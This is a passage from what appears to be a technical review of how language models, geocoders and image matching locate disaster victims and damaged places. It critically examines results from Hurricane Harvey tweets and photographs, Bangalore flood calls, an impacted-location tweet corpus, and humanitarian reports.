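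Exact matching had the opposite effect. For one tweet, GPT-4 returned "the intersection of I-45 & N. Main Street" where the labellers had marked "I-45 & N. Main Street", which counted as both a missed location and a false one. For another, it returned "convention center at NRG Park" where the labellers had marked only "NRG Park", although the longer answer is arguably more useful. When Hu and colleagues accepted answers that overlapped by more than 75%, missed locations fell by 30% and false ones by 28%, so most of the errors were not just differences in wording.

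When an answer also had to include the right location type, GPT-4's F1 was 0.644 and GPT-3's was 0.573. GPT-4 did well on house number addresses, returning 200 of 263 (76%) with the correct wording and type, but poorly on road segments, which it often labelled as streets or junctions. In the second invented post, labelling the stretch of highway with the truck on it as a junction would reduce it to a single point, while labelling it as a street would extend it to the whole of Highway 90.

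Hu and colleagues tested only toponym recognition in this experiment. They did not geocode the results, so their scores do not measure how many map pins would have been placed at the right house.

### Matching a photograph to a place

Some posts give their location in a picture of a street sign, a shop front or an SOS message. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-enhanced disaster geolocalization using implicit geoinformation from multimodal data*, combined language models with map services to locate 1,000 images and 1,000 texts from the Harvey collection, and placed 45% of them within 1 km. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterTD*, took the 1,000 images and added a visual check. Their system works in three steps:

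1. GPT-4o, which accepts pictures as well as text, reads the place clues in the photograph, such as a street name, a house number or the name of a shop.
2. Google Maps turns the clues into candidate locations. A full address usually gives one. A chain restaurant can give dozens, and the system can limit the search to the disaster area. If the photograph shows several names, the system favours locations that agree with as many of them as possible.
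3. The system fetches an overhead picture of each candidate, taken by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, and a street-level picture where one exists. An image model called DINOv2 converts every picture into a list of numbers. The system compares the lists by cosine similarity and chooses the candidate whose overhead picture is most like the photograph.

A photograph taken from a flooded pavement looks nothing like a roof seen from above, so the image model needs training before the third step can work. The training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

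L = λ₁·L(photograph, street view) + λ₂·L(street view, overhead) + λ₃·L(photograph, overhead)

Each term is small when two pictures of the same place get similar lists and pictures of different places get dissimilar ones. The street view links the photograph to the overhead picture because it shares the photograph's viewpoint and the overhead picture's location.

One test photograph showed signs for McDonald's, Chili's and Subway. At least one candidate location was 38 km from the right place, and the visual check identified the correct one. Another photograph showed a nail salon and a chiropractor side by side, a pair of names distinctive enough that even the wrong candidates were only 140 and 230 m away.

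Yin and colleagues compared the full system with each half alone. One half used GPT-4o and Google Maps without the visual check, and the other used the image model to search for a match without candidates from the text.

| Distance from the true location | GPT-4o and Google Maps | Image matching only, with street views | DisasterTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m | 27.9% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| Within 100 m | 31.2% | 40.6% | 52.1% |
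| Within 250 m | 36.5% | 46.2% | 58.0% |
| Within 500 m | 39.2% | 51.4% | 62.4% |
| Within 1,000 m | 47.3% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

Ambiguous names caused more difficulty than reading the signs. GPT-4o recognised the place names correctly in 88% of the images. It did best, at 92%, on images with a single ambiguous name, yet GPT-4o and Google Maps placed only 30% of those within 1 km of the correct location. A newer model would probably read a blurred sign better, but a legible "McDonald's" sign still doesn't identify the branch. The visual check raised the share placed within 1 km from 30% to 65% for images with a single ambiguous name, and from 60% to 79% for those with a single clear name.

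DisasterTD's median error is 0.68 km, but its mean error is 11.33 km because its failures are large. DisasterTD placed half of the 1,000 images within 0.68 km of the right location, so those errors add up to at most 340 km of the 11,330 km total. The other 500 images must be off by about 22 km on average, which is enough to place an image on the other side of Houston.

Yin and colleagues attribute the gap between median and mean to a few severe failures. If there were only 50, their errors would have to average about 220 km, nearly the distance from Houston to Austin. If a typical failure is closer to the 38 km in the McDonald's example, nearly 300 of the 1,000 images were misplaced by about that much. People using the map could not tell these pins from the accurate ones, because the system does not estimate its own uncertainty. Yin and colleagues suggest adding such an estimate and having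 people check the results.

The median error of 680 m also conflicts with the accuracy figures. If 52.1% of the images had been placed within 100 m of the right location, the median would be below 100 m. Yin and colleagues probably calculated the errors from the system's first choice but defined accuracy so that any of several top-ranked choices could count. The 52.1% may therefore include images for which the right location was the second or third choice. If so, a crew that went to the first choice would get within 100 m less than half the time.

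The images were also easier to locate than those in a live feed, because Yin and colleagues used only images with clear geographic cues. Only 134 of the 1,000 were SOS messages or phone numbers, and these have no separate score. Most of the others show street signs and businesses, so the results are better evidence about locating photographs of Houston than about locating people who need rescue.

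### Running a large model on every post

Requests with a usable location are rare. In *Mapping Natural Disasters Using Social Media Posts with an Encoder-Decoder Model*, Ekhtari, Niccolai and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 to extract place names from 500,000 Harvey tweets. The model found a city, county, state or similar area in more than 203,000 tweets, but a street, address or junction in only about 5,000, or 1%. If a model invented a street, address or junction for just 1% of the remaining 495,000 tweets, it would add 4,950 false locations, about as many as the real ones.

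Ekhtari and colleagues also measured how long the work took. To avoid errors from Google's usage limits, they sent 50 tweets per request and at most five requests at a time. A million tweets took about 20 hours, or roughly 830 a minute. At the peak of Hurricane Sandy, tweets arrived nearly twenty times as fast. Most of this gap is due to the limits on their subscription, so an agency that paid for more capacity could process tweets faster.

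As an alternative, they fine-tuned Flan-T5, a much smaller Google model, which took about 15 hours. They report that it processes 800 tweets in just under a minute, about the same speed as Gemini, although they describe its latency as much lower than a large model's. Its advantages are that it runs on a single graphics card, has no fee per tweet and is not subject to an outside company's limits. However, it accepts only 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, too few for detailed instructions, such as how to tell a flooded town from one that a tweet merely mentions.

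The small model reached an F1 of 0.87 against human labels on tweets about Hurricane Helene, which struck the south-eastern United States in 2024. Most of the toponyms in those tweets were states, counties and cities, which are the easiest to recognise. The model reached 0.83 on Harvey, but Gemini had supplied those labels, so this score measures agreement with Gemini. The team checked by hand 100 of the tweets Gemini had labelled and found that it had failed to detect about ten toponyms correctly.

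Filtering the tweets first and running the large model only on what remains takes less computation. Hu and Wang's list of 70 words reduced the seven million tweets to 15,834, which Gemini could process in about 20 minutes at the speed above. The filter would miss anyone who described a location without using any of the listed words.

Using a commercial model also means sending the addresses of people in danger to another company. Hu and colleagues raise this concern and ask who would own the data and whether the police could demand it. When they asked ChatGPT for the addresses of people who had needed help during Harvey, it declined to give any.

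### Outside Houston

The prompt with 22 examples should be easy to adapt. Hu and colleagues expect it to work unchanged elsewhere in the United States and suggest replacing the examples with local ones in other countries, but they tested neither. The later steps depend more on conditions in Houston, where Google Maps has house numbers, NOAA took aerial photographs after the storm, and street-level images cover much of the city. Residents also tend to know their postal address and write it in a standard order.

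In Bangalore, India, volunteers hear locations such as "second house after the bridge" and "behind the old temple". During one flood, a neighbour phoned for an elderly couple who had run out of medication. The neighbour gave the names of their building and locality, but both names occur in several parts of the city, and the line kept dropping. Help took two days to arrive.

*Where Exactly Are You?* (Vasisth, 2025), a master's thesis, describes this case and tests five geocoding services on 117 locations that the relief group Robin Hood Army had collected during floods in Bangalore. For three of the services, GPT-OSS 20B, a language model that anyone can download, first rewrote each location as a tidy address. Vasisth tried eight prompts. One simply told the model to correct the spelling and order, another gave it a list of local place names and nicknames, and another told it to act as a mapping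 expert with 15 years' experience of Bangalore.

| Service | Locations returned, out of 117 | Returned locations within 500 m | Median error | Median error after rewriting, best and worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 107 | 62.6% | 229 m | 306 m to 540 m |
| OLA Maps (Indian) | 106 | 61.3% | 280 m | 140 m to 288 m |
| OpenCage | 88 | 8.0% | 9.4 km | 3.9 km to 9.7 km |
| Pelias | 107 | 5.6% | 7.2 km | not tested |
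| Nominatim | 2 | too few to score | too few to score | not tested |

The percentages leave out locations for which a service returned nothing. If those count as failures, Google Maps placed 67 of the 117 locations (57%) within 500 m. Among the locations it returned, 69% were within 500 m when the description was complete, and 53% when it was partial or relied on a landmark. Nominatim and Pelias, which a small charity could install for free, were close to useless here. Regional differences also affect the geocoding of humanitarian reports.

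Rewriting made Google Maps less accurate with all eight prompts. One prompt included the distance between the model's previous attempt and the true location, which nobody would know in a real flood, but the median error still rose to 480 m. With OLA Maps, seven of the eight prompts reduced the median error, and the best configuration put 67.9% of the returned locations within 500 m of the true location, a higher share than Google Maps achieved without rewriting.

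The evidence for the improvement is weak. Only three of the 24 combinations of service and prompt differed significantly from the original, and none involved OLA Maps, where the lowest p-value was 0.42. In two of the three, Google Maps got worse, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. These results are also weak, since about one in 24 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance, although the consistent direction across prompts supports them. In the third, OpenCage improved, but its best median error of 3.9 km is still far too large for a rescue.

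Vasisth suggests that Google Maps already handles untidy queries well and that rewriting them removes useful clues, while OLA Maps works better with formal addresses, but does not test this explanation. A relief group would need to test rewriting on local addresses with the geocoder it uses before adding the step. The results may be too favourable for the poorest parts of Bangalore, because Robin Hood Army worked mainly in formal neighbourhoods and all the descriptions were in English or in local names spelled with English letters.

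## Telling damaged places from places merely mentioned

The systems tested on Harvey tweets look for every place a post names, including places the disaster never reached. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) introduces a narrower task, using a tweet about the Greek wildfires of July 2018 as an example. The tweet reports 80 deaths in the coastal town of Mati and ends with hashtags for Athens and Greece, but the only correct answer is Mati. A pin in central Athens would be about 25 km from the fire.

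*Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026), a review, treats telling damaged places from those merely mentioned as a separate step after toponym recognition and geocoding. It gives the example of a flood that destroys a bridge in Bonn and leaves 100 children in Cologne without school. A program that only lists the places and the damage may record both kinds of damage in both cities.

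Some recent systems don't check whether the places people mention were damaged. Ekhtari and colleagues drew heat maps from the place names their model found in tweets about Hurricanes Helene and Harvey, whether or not the tweets reported damage there. On the Harvey map, each mention of an address or named building raises the value of the area within 2 km, and mentions in widely retweeted posts count for more. A shelter whose address thousands of people shared would therefore show up as strongly as a flooded street. For Helene, they note that the states mentioned most, Georgia and Florida, match the area the hurricane hit, but this match doesn't show whether the method can identify damaged towns or streets.

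### A corpus of damaged places

To test the narrower task, Hameed and colleagues needed tweets with the damaged places marked. They started from existing work on the HumAID tweets. *IDRISI-RE* (Suwaileh, Elsayed and Imran, 2023) marks the place names in these tweets for training and testing toponym recognition. *IDRISI-D*, by the same team, covers English and Arabic and links each name to an actual place. Neither dataset records whether the disaster hit the place.

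Hameed and colleagues built a corpus of English tweets from IDRISI-D that fall into three of HumAID's categories: injured or dead people, infrastructure damage, and missing or found people. It has 1,461 tweets from 19 disasters in 11 countries. The tweets contain 3,359 impacts (words such as "flooded" or "dead") and mention 2,649 locations, of which only 1,831 are impacted.

The other 818 mentions, 31% of the total, do not identify damaged places. If a program mapped every mention as damage, 31% of the points would be wrong, even if it recognised and geocoded every name perfectly.

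Some of these errors are worse than others. A pin on Greece is too vague to be useful but not exactly false, because Greece contains Mati. Another tweet in the corpus reports damage to Pakistan's Jatlaan canal, which it says comes from the Mangla dam and irrigates Punjab. A pin on the dam could send engineers to the wrong structure. Hameed and colleagues do not report how many of the 818 locations merely contain a damaged place and how many lie elsewhere.

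The share would probably be higher in a live feed, which also contains tweets that report no damage or casualties.

### Labelling rules and agreement

Two annotators, each with at least a master's degree, marked the impacts and impacted locations, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. Under the rules, the annotators were to mark a place only if the post located an impact there. They were to include misspellings, abbreviations such as "NZ", and hashtags that consist only of a place name, such as #dallas but not #prayfordallas.

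A few of the annotation rules would cause problems on a map. A hotel counts as a damaged object, not a location, unless its name is part of a location, as in "DoubleTree Hotel Orlando Airport". A system that follows this rule could drop the name of a collapsed hotel, which a rescue crew would need. The annotators also had to mark "not damaged" as an impact when a post reported that a road was intact. If they marked the road's location too, a model trained on the corpus would learn to return undamaged places.

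The canal tweet shows how hard the rules are to apply. It ends with the word "earthquake" in a hashtag, followed by "AJK Mirpur", a city in Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Hameed and colleagues count both the canal and AJK Mirpur as impacted in the body of their paper, but their annotation guidelines, which use the same tweet as an example, count only the canal. If a model returned both places, one of its two answers would be wrong under the guidelines, though both would match the body of the paper.

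They measured agreement between the two annotators with Cohen's kappa, a counterpart of the Fleiss' kappa reported for HumAID:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for impacted locations and 0.61 for impacts. If two people labelling at random would agree half the time, these values would mean the annotators agreed on about 90% and 80% of decisions. They had more trouble with impacts because the descriptions often overlap. One person may mark "found dead" where another marks only "dead".

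As with HumAID, this disagreement makes an F1 of 1.00 unattainable, especially for impacts. Kappa is on a different scale from F1, so it does not show the highest achievable F1. An F1 score between the two annotators would be directly comparable, but Hameed and colleagues do not report one.

The guidelines had the annotators label the same 300 tweets and then a separate set of 612 each. If they followed this plan, about four-fifths of the tweets had only one annotator, but Hameed and colleagues write elsewhere that two annotators analysed each tweet.

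### Prompts, checks and fine-tuning

Hameed and colleagues first tested how well five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, find all the locations in a tweet, damaged or not. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, did best. With a final check on its answers, it reached an F1 between 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.81 for spaCy, the best of five ready-made recognisers.

The check is a short program that deletes any place not named in the tweet and corrects the count when the model lists a place too many times. Without it, Llama scored between 0.74 and 0.78, below spaCy. The check removes invented towns, but it cannot remove Athens from the model's list for the tweet about Mati, because the tweet mentions Athens.

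The team wrote three styles of prompt with help from ChatGPT. The basic prompt gave plain instructions, the persona prompt began with an instruction to act as an emergency responder, and the chain-of-thought prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The choice of prompt made almost no difference to how well the model found locations. For damaged places, the team reports results only for the persona prompt with six worked examples. In that prompt, they instructed the model to extract impacts and locations that require action from responders, and to leave out vague locations such as "the region" and any location without a direct impact.

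One example in the prompt is a tweet in which the Greek prime minister accepts responsibility for the tragedy in Mati. The correct answer lists Mati but not Greece, which only identifies the politician. Linguists call this use of a place name associative. Excluding associative names would not be enough, however, because Punjab in the canal tweet is an ordinary reference to a region.

The model returns separate lists of impacts and locations, and nothing links each impact to the place where it happened. For the flood in Bonn and Cologne, a perfect answer would list both cities and both kinds of damage, but a responder still could not tell which city had lost its bridge.

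Llama 3.3 70B was too large to fine-tune on the team's hardware, so they used Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 997 tweets. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each of the model's weight matrices W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices. Here, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 3,000 by 3,000 W, this requires training 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million.

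### Fewer false pins, more missed places

The team tested the models on 300 other tweets from the corpus:

| Model | F1, impacts | Precision, impacted locations | Recall, impacted locations | F1, impacted locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, not fine-tuned | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, not fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

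In the study by Hameed and colleagues, fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.69 for impacts but by only 0.01 for impacted locations. The claim in their abstract that the fine-tuned model substantially outperforms the baseline therefore holds only for impacts.

Fine-tuning made the small model add fewer wrong places but miss more damaged ones. For every 100 damaged places, it found 83 and added about 45 wrong ones before fine-tuning, and found 70 and added about 21 wrong ones afterward. The untuned large model found the most, 89, but added about 55 wrong ones. A team that checks each report by phone might prefer the large model, but a team with one helicopter might prefer the fine-tuned one because it lists fewer wrong places.

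These scores are only slightly better than a system would get by mapping every place it recognised, damaged or not. In the recognition test, Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.92 with its best prompt. If 69% of the places it correctly recognised were damaged, as in the whole corpus, mapping all of its answers would give a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.69. When asked for damaged places alone, the same model had an F1 of 0.73. The comparison is rough, partly because the recognition test also counted repeated mentions, but it suggests that the model had difficulty telling damaged places from those merely mentioned.

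Hameed and colleagues describe several kinds of error but do not count them. The model often returned too much or too little of a name, such as "Jatlaan" for "Jatlaan canal" or "Marlborough" for "Marlborough Sounds". It also confused levels of geography. In "Jhelum, Pakistan", it might return the country when only the city should count. Occasionally it listed an impact as a location.

They suggest giving partial credit for overlapping answers in future tests. One such measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words across the two, so "Jatlaan" would score 0.5 against "Jatlaan canal". This would score the model more fairly but would not show how far off the pin is. In another of their examples, "Athens" would get partial credit against "regions surrounding Athens", but a geocoder would place it in the city instead of around it.

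### Disasters left out of the training

As in the fine-tuning test by Han and colleagues, the training and test tweets came from the same 19 disasters, so the model could have learned during training that Mati burned. To test the method on unfamiliar events, Hameed and colleagues removed one disaster at a time from the training data and tested the model on that disaster's tweets. They trained one version on all the other disasters and another only on those of the same type.

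| Disaster | Test tweets | Share of mentioned locations that were impacted | F1, trained on all other disasters | F1, trained on the same type (training tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaikōura earthquake, New Zealand, 2016 | 60 | 71% | 0.66 | 0.67 (252) |
| Hurricane Harvey, United States, 2017 | 145 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.75 (255) |
| Wildfires in Greece, 2018 | 312 | 68% | 0.77 | 0.65 (70) |
| Earthquake in Pakistan, 2019 | 89 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.49 (223) |

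The model did worst on the earthquake in Pakistan, where half of the places in the tweets were not damaged. After training on all the other disasters, it had a precision of 0.62 there, which was still better than listing every place mentioned. For Harvey and Kaikōura, its precision was 0.74 and 0.67, slightly lower than a perfect list of every place mentioned would have had.

The Greek score may be too high because the prompt for all of these tests included the example about the prime minister, which gives Mati as the answer. The prompt gave no such help with the other three disasters. Hameed and colleagues also do not report the untuned model's scores on the four disasters, so the results do not show whether fine-tuning helps with an event the model has not seen.

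Training on the same type of disaster improved the extraction of impacts in all four tests, most for Greece, where F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.76. This makes sense because earthquakes and fires do different kinds of damage, which people describe in different words. For impacted locations, the same training made little difference in two tests and lowered the score in the others.

The drop for Greece is probably due more to the small training set than to wildfires. Training ran for at most 80 steps of 8 tweets each, or 640 tweets counting repeats. With only 70 wildfire tweets, the model would have processed each one about nine times and may have memorised their place names. The version trained on 1,149 tweets from other disasters would have processed just over half of them, once each. A fair comparison would use training sets of equal size.

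### Calls for help, newer models and Chinese posts

The corpus leaves out requests for help and reports of evacuations, which Hameed and colleagues consider important for humanitarian coordination but less informative for emergency response. This is a strange choice for a system meant to direct responders, because a request may be the only sign that someone is trapped, and it may not mention damage. In one tweet from the Kerala floods, which the team used as an example for the recognition test, the writer reports that their parents are stranded in Madavana without food or water. A model trained to look for deaths and broken roads might well miss such a message, and these tests don't measure how often it would.

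The models are also old. Meta released both versions of Llama in 2024, and the only one that Hameed and colleagues fine-tuned is small enough to run on a laptop. No published study seems to have repeated the task on this corpus with a leading model from 2026. Such a model might do better on the canal tweet, but the two untuned Llama models had the same F1 for impacted locations even though one has more than 20 times as many parameters as the other. Inconsistent labels may again limit how much a better model can raise the score. Any new test should also use recent disasters, since a large model may have learned from news stories in its training data which towns burned in 2018.

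Other researchers have started to build the distinction into their systems. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) tells a model reading United Nations documents to list only directly affected places. Wang et al. propose a method for social media posts that first checks whether a place name is related to the disaster, then picks out the affected place if the post names several.

*Fine-grained flood disaster information extraction incorporating multiple semantic features* describes a system that arranges place names from posts about the July 2021 flood in Zhengzhou, China, into a tree and follows its branches to assemble complete addresses. This could prevent errors like the one with "Jhelum, Pakistan", because the city and the country would form a single address instead of two competing answers. A language model then extracts details for each location, such as water depth and whether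 people are trapped, instead of producing unlinked lists as Hameed and colleagues' prompt does.

The system reached an F1 of 0.94 for addresses, and an accuracy of 85% for water depth and 88% for trapped people. The address score measures whether the system found the address, not whether the place had flooded, so it is not comparable with the 0.74 on English tweets. The test may have been very small, because the unrounded accuracies, 0.8485 and 0.8788, match 28 and 29 correct answers out of 33, although a test set of any multiple of 33 could produce the same figures. The study also compared the flooded locations from the posts with monitoring data. Unlike labels based on the text alone, such as those for the 1,461 English tweets, this comparison can reveal posts that are wrong about where the water was.

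## Finding places in humanitarian reports

Aid agencies describe crises in situation reports, bulletins and assessments, which are longer than tweets and name many more places. One page may mention a flooded district, the town where displaced families went, the port where supplies landed and the governments that paid for them. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models find the places in such documents and link them to a gazetteer, and whether accuracy differs between rich and poor countries.

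The documents come from a collection that Fekih, Tamagnone and colleagues describe in *HumSet* (2022). It holds 16,857 reports and news articles in English, French and Spanish, which analysts used in 46 relief operations between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 24 were in Central and South America, 14 in Africa, 8 in Asia and none in Europe.

For *Leave no Place Behind*, Belliardo, Kalimeri and Mejova (2023) had specialists mark the place names in 469 of the English documents. They kept only the first 4,000 characters of each (roughly 650 words) to cover more documents. The median excerpt contained 25 place names. Cafferata and colleagues reused 467 of these documents, so their results apply to the openings of reports. They give no results for French, the language of many reports from West Africa and Haiti.

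### Literal and associative place names

In *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation*, Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier (2018) call a toponym literal if it refers to a physical place, and associative if it refers to something connected with a place. In "the US Embassy in Nairobi", Nairobi is literal and US is associative. The embassy is in Kenya, so mapping it to the United States would be an error.

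In 200 news articles from around the world, Gritta and colleagues found 2,720 toponyms, of which 46.5% were associative. The examples below are invented.

| Associative use | Example | Share of all toponyms |
|---|---|---|
| A place name that stands for a government, team or other body | Khartoum rejected the offer | 13.7% |
| Part of an organisation's name | Kenya Red Cross | 10.3% |
| An adjective describing something other than a place | Turkish tents | 9.4% |
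| A noun describing something other than a place | the Norway delegation | 9.1% |
| A person from a place | two Malians | 2.7% |
| A person or company that shares a place's name | Paris phoned the clinic | 0.7% |
| A language | leaflets in French | 0.6% |

Labeling toponyms as literal or associative is harder than finding them. Gritta and colleagues trained a tagger that reached an F1 of 0.89 for finding toponyms, but 0.78 when it also had to label each one.

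Cafferata and colleagues looked only for literal toponyms. In their prompt, they instruct the model to include refugee camps, roads, borders and phrases with a direction, such as "southern Spain", and to leave out languages, nationalities and names like "US Supreme Court". Literal toponyms are a broader category than the impacted locations that Hameed and colleagues looked for in tweets. For example, if ministers meet in Geneva to pledge money for flood victims elsewhere, Geneva is a literal toponym but not an impacted location.

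### Lists and marked-up copies

Language models can drop or reorder words when they reproduce a long text, so Cafferata and colleagues split each document into chunks. Their program splits at blank lines if that keeps every chunk within set limits. Otherwise it tries full stops, line breaks, tabs, commas and finally spaces, in that order. If a separator allows several splits, the program uses the one with the most even chunk lengths.

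The model receives one chunk of text at a time, with instructions and an example. It either lists only the place names, in order and with repeats, or copies the whole chunk and puts marks around each place name. Copying becomes less reliable as texts get longer, so Cafferata and colleagues used chunks of 200 to 500 characters for copying and 1,000 to 2,000 characters for lists.

These are the scores under partial matching, which accepts any answer that overlaps with the correct one:

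| Model | List: precision | List: recall | Marked copy: precision | Marked copy: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning version | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek, chat version | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

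Copying the document raised recall for all seven models and lowered precision for six. Cafferata and colleagues suggest that a model that has to reproduce every word is less likely to skip a place, but more likely to mark associative names as well. The trade-off was worthwhile for GPT-5, which found 4 more places in every 100 and lost only one point of precision. Copying also costs more, because the model has to write out the entire document.

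The experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from the format, because the chunks also differed in length. A 300-character chunk contains fewer places to overlook, but it may cut off the words that show that a name is associative. Asking for lists from short chunks would have separated the two effects.

Other studies disagree about which format is better overall. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models to identify several kinds of names. On two general datasets, the average F1 was about 0.92 for marked copies and 0.91 for lists grouped by category. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) reports that structured lists did better for models given examples in the prompt. On a biomedical dataset, GPT-4o scored 0.83 with structured lists and 0.80 with marked copies, and the gap was wider for GPT-4o mini. A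 team would have to test both formats on its own model and documents.

### When a report names a town twice

A list does not show where each place occurred in the text. The program has to find each name's position afterwards, both to highlight it for a reviewer and to give the geocoder the right surrounding words. In an example from Cafferata and colleagues, an aid convoy leaves Goma, passes through Bukavu and Kigali, and returns to Goma. A model might list these towns in the wrong order, as Goma, Goma, Bukavu, Kigali.

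A simple program would match each name to its next occurrence in the text. It would match the two Gomas to the beginning and end of the sentence, then find no Bukavu or Kigali after that point. Cafferata and colleagues instead use dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by combining the solutions of smaller ones. It finds the matching that keeps the names in order and places as many of them as possible. If M(i, p) is the largest number of names that the program can match from the i-th name onward, using only text after position p, then:

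M(i, p) = max { M(i + 1, p), 1 + M(i + 1, q) }

Here q can be any position after p where the i-th name occurs. The left-hand option skips the name, and the right-hand option matches it at q. In the example, the program skips one listed "Goma" and matches the other three names. It still misses the convoy's return to Goma, because the model listed that mention out of order.

The method cannot always distinguish between literal and associative uses of a name. If a report says that the US Embassy thanked charities in the US, and the model correctly lists "US" once, that entry matches both occurrences equally well. Cafferata and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence in which Nairobi comes between the two mentions of the US, but their method should handle that sentence correctly because only the later "US" comes after Nairobi.

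Asking for more information in the list can also help. Zhan and colleagues tested a format in which the model numbers each occurrence of a name, so the final Goma would be "Goma, 2". This format scored about the same as the other lists on the general datasets. When they asked for exact character positions instead, average F1 fell to 0.54, because language models are bad at counting characters.

### Scores for finding places

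Cafferata and colleagues also scored each system under exact matching, which accepts "Rosario in Santa Fe province" but not "Rosario" alone.

| System | Exact precision | Exact recall | Exact F1 | Partial precision | Partial recall | Partial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, marked copy | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, list | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
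| spaCy transformer, ready-made | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| spaCy transformer, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o and the fine-tuned spaCy model tied for the best exact F1. The partial scores don't support Cafferata and colleagues' conclusion that language models outperform ready-made recognisers under both exact and partial matching. The ready-made spaCy transformer, which is free and needs no prompt, had a partial F1 of 0.93, against 0.92 for GPT-5. GPT-5 did have better recall, missing about 1 place in 100, while the ready-made spaCy model missed 6. Recall matters here because Cafferata and colleagues expect experts to review the highlighted places, and an expert can delete a false highlight much more easily than notice a missing one.

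The 99% may overstate how many individual places GPT-5 found. All the systems combine neighbouring names, so "Milan, Naples, and Rome" is a single answer. Partial matching counts an overlap with any part of that answer as a match.

The reference set may also favour the two systems that tied at 0.84, GPT-4o with lists and a fine-tuned spaCy transformer, because of how Cafferata and colleagues corrected its labels. They found gaps and mistakes in the labels from *Leave no Place Behind* and fixed them in two rounds. One annotator compared the labels with GPT-4o's lists and settled each difference. Another then compared the result with the output of the same spaCy model before fine-tuning. A place that the labels and both models had missed would therefore have stayed missing.

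GPT-4o's scores are consistent with such an advantage. Its exact precision with lists was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the next-best language models, but its lead under partial matching was only 0.01. GPT-4o therefore stood out mainly in where it began and ended each phrase, as would be expected if an annotator often accepted its wording. However, the labels are not simply copies of its answers, since it missed 14% of the places even under partial matching.

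RoBERTa's partial recall of 0.52 here is probably too low. In tests by Belliardo and colleagues on nearly the same documents, a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 0.95 with about the same precision. One possible cause is that the model accepts only 512 tokens at a time and the program cut off the rest of each excerpt. That would have lost about half the places without lowering precision.

### An agent that searches a gazetteer

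For geocoding, Cafferata and colleagues built an agent, meaning a language model that can call other software and choose its next step from the results. The agent receives a place name with the surrounding text and searches GeoNames through Pelias. Pelias did badly on street addresses in Bangalore, but here it only has to look up towns, regions and countries. Suppose that a report on Lebanon describes a clinic in Tripoli that has run out of insulin. The agent could proceed as follows:

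1. It searches for "Tripoli" and adds Lebanon's country code, because the report is about Lebanon.
2. It selects an entry from the results by its GeoNames number, notes why the place appears in the report, and records whether the name is literal.
3. It ends the task and gives a reason for stopping.

The prompt allows at most 15 actions in total and two searches per place. The model's written reasons make its answers easier to check, but they may not reflect how it reached them.

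The comparison system, a set of rules by Belliardo and colleagues, collects GeoNames entries with a matching name. It ranks national capitals first, then countries, then places in the country the document seems to be about, followed by larger administrative areas and places with bigger populations. These rules would place the clinic in Libya, because Libya's Tripoli is a capital and Lebanon's is not.

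Cafferata and colleagues tested both systems on 47 documents containing 969 toponyms. The agent chose the exact GeoNames entry with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.69 and 0.59 for the rule-based system. The agent matched about 770 toponyms correctly and about 100 incorrectly, and left about 100 unmatched. The rule-based system matched about 570 correctly and about 260 incorrectly, and left about 140 unmatched. Two annotators chose the correct entries by reviewing the output of both systems, so they may have overlooked better entries that neither system proposed.

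The agent was much less reliable at recognising associative names. It flagged 1,534 of the place names in the full reference set as not literal, but two annotators who reviewed them removed only 205, or 13%. A system that deleted every flagged name would lose many real places.

Cafferata and colleagues acknowledge that the agent inherits the biases of GeoNames, which covers the United States and other Western countries more fully than the rest of the world. Belliardo and colleagues add that refugee camps open and close faster than gazetteers record them. But doing without a gazetteer would probably be worse. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, tested five text encoders, smaller language models that convert text into numbers for comparison. In a search for descriptions of places in Australia, one encoder ranked Nelson, in New Zealand, above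 every major Australian city. Making the search follow a gazetteer's hierarchy of countries and provinces reduced large errors but did little to pinpoint exact locations.

### Three published errors

Cafferata and colleagues publish three examples of geocoding errors but do not count how often each kind occurs.

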